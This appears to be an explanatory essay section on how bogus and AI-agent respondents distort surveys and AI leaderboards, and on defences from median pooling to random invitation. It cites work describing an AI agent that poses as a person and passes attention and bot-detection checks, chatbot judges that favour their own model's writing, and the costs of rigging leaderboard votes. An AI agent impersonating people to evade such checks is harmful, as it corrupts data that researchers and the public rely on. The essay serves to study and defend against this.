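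Bogus survey answers were a problem before chatbots. *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes a survey that asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among respondents under 30, 12% said yes, although the true share rounds to zero.

Bogus answers distort estimates of rare behaviour the most. Suppose 2% of adults have made a major medical decision on a chatbot's advice alone. If 5% of respondents are bogus and half of them say yes to the question, the survey's estimate will be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50%, or 4.4%, more than double the true figure. If the true figure were 50%, the same bogus respondents would not change the estimate.

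AI systems can now give much more convincing answers than a person who clicks at random. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires while posing as a person with a given background. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, such as instructions to pick a particular answer. It also got past questions meant to expose software by asking for things that a machine can do but most people can't. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, would have changed who led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. So few would have been enough partly because the polls were close, which is the near-tie problem again.

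Westwood showed what an agent can do, but that is little evidence of how many respondents already use one. Estimates of actual use come mostly from tasks that involve writing. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked users of a popular paid-research site whether they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions, and 34% said they had. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise texts. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The experiments date from 2023, when the tools were worse and fewer people had them. Ticking a box takes less effort than writing a summary, so people may have less reason to use a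 chatbot for it.

Attention checks can even increase the share of AI agents in a sample while giving the organiser false confidence in the data. Suppose a survey has 900 human respondents and 100 AI agents. If 3% of the people fail a check because they are tired or distracted, and 0.2% of the agents fail, the organiser removes 27 people and probably no agents. The agents' share of the sample rises from 10% to 10.3%, and the organiser now believes the data are clean.

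The harm from AI-written answers depends on the question. They might improve the result on a forecasting question, since several AI systems now forecast more accurately than the public's median. But the result would no longer be the public's forecast, and if many respondents used the same chatbot, their errors would be nearly identical. An AI system's answer to a question about what people fear or want from AI has no value, even if it sounds plausible.

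When annotators use a chatbot to judge AI output, it may be judging its own writing. Suppose 100 annotators compare replies from models A and B, which people like equally. Seventy judge for themselves and split evenly, while the other 30 paste both replies into a chatbot that runs on model A and always prefers its own style. A then wins 65% of the votes, a lead of about 108 points on Arena's scale. Real models favor their own writing less strongly than this. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that older models, including GPT-4, tended to score their own writing above texts that people considered equally good.

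The usual quality checks would favour the 30 because they agree with one another perfectly. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, would tend to rate them as the most skilled annotators and give them extra weight. If the company then trains its next model on these labels, the model's style will move closer to A's, and a chatbot based on A may rate the new model's replies even higher in the next round. Agreement would rise at each step even though no person liked the replies any better.

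### Defences, from cheapest to dearest

Robust pooling, such as taking the median, costs almost nothing and excludes nobody. Suppose 100 honest forecasts average 20%, and somebody adds ten false ones of 100%. The mean rises to (100 × 20 + 10 × 100) / 110, or about 27%. The median shifts from halfway between the 50th and 51st lowest honest forecasts to halfway between the 55th and 56th. If most honest forecasts are near 20%, the median will hardly change.

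The median can move a long way if the panel is split. If 50 people say 5% and 50 say 35%, the honest median is 20%. Ten false answers of 35% or more raise it to 35% and move the mean less. A median also discards information from well-informed people with extreme views. No pooling rule can help much once the false entries outnumber the honest ones.

Pairwise ratings have no simple equivalent of the median. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models near the top. The largest gain from entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record. With their strictest filter, rigged models still rose by six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter also discards honest votes when the result is unexpected. It would probably have removed many such votes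 from Huang, Shen and colleagues' data, including the two freak defeats that decided first place, and so changed the ranking.

Delaying publication is also easy. If members of a forecasting panel can't see the running average, they can't work out how far to exaggerate to shift it. If a leaderboard's operators wait a week before counting new votes, they have time to look for bursts of suspicious ones, and a bettor who tries to rig the ranking at the last minute can't tell whether it worked. But users have to wait for news of a model that everyone is discussing, and outsiders can't watch for irregularities as they happen. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the published ratings, which makes it harder for riggers to imitate ordinary voters. More noise exposes more riggers but also puts more models in the wrong order.

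If one item in ten is a hidden test, an organiser who pays for 1,000 labels gets only 900 for real items. Repeated items and items with known answers catch careless people, but an AI agent will usually pass them. In surveys, an implausible claim such as the submarine licence works in much the same way. Organisers should use several tests before they exclude anyone, since an honest person can misread one.

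A leaderboard can test its voters without extra items by comparing each person's votes with everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flagged anyone whose voting pattern would occur by chance less than 1% of the time among ordinary users. That threshold flags about 10,000 of every million honest voters. These will often be people with unusual tastes or needs, whose votes are the most important to keep. Both teams also found that a rigger who carefully imitated ordinary voters could escape most of these checks.

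Identity checks and rate limits cost more in lost participants. Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote the price of an attack as a sum:

cost = accounts × price per account + requests × price per request + preparation

With no defences, one account is enough and requests are practically free, so the only real cost is the preparation, which the researchers put at $440. The move from second place to first takes 45,000 requests. If a site allowed 100 requests per account and an account cost $1, the rigger would need 450 accounts, and the total would rise only to $890. If the site also refused repeated requests, which the researchers estimated would add $2.20 per request, the total would be nearly $100,000. That is more than most bettors could hope to win on an Arena market, though perhaps not more than a company would spend on advertising. A company promoting its own model would also pay less, because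 it knows that model better than an outsider does.

These checks also affect honest visitors. A login requirement turns away people who don't want to give an email address or phone number, and those who stay may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggested basing the request limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for instance by setting it at the median number of requests. Up to half of honest users, the most active ones, would then reach the limit. This would also reduce the influence of people who vote all day, which may be a benefit.

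Random invitation is the most expensive defence and the hardest to get around. Suppose a rigger has 100 fake accounts among a company's million users. All 100 can fill in an open questionnaire. If the company instead invites 1,000 users at random, it has only about a 10% chance of inviting even one fake account. An invited person can still paste the questions into a chatbot, so the organiser may want to interview some of the sample by phone or in person and compare the answers.

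An invited panel excludes everyone else and produces few votes. If 1,000 invited people cast 20 votes each on five models, each model appears in about 8,000 comparisons and its margin of error is roughly 8 points, or somewhat more because one person's votes resemble each other. Spread over 100 models, the same votes give each model 400 comparisons and a margin of 34 points. An invited panel can therefore check the top of a leaderboard, but replacing the whole table would take a far larger panel.
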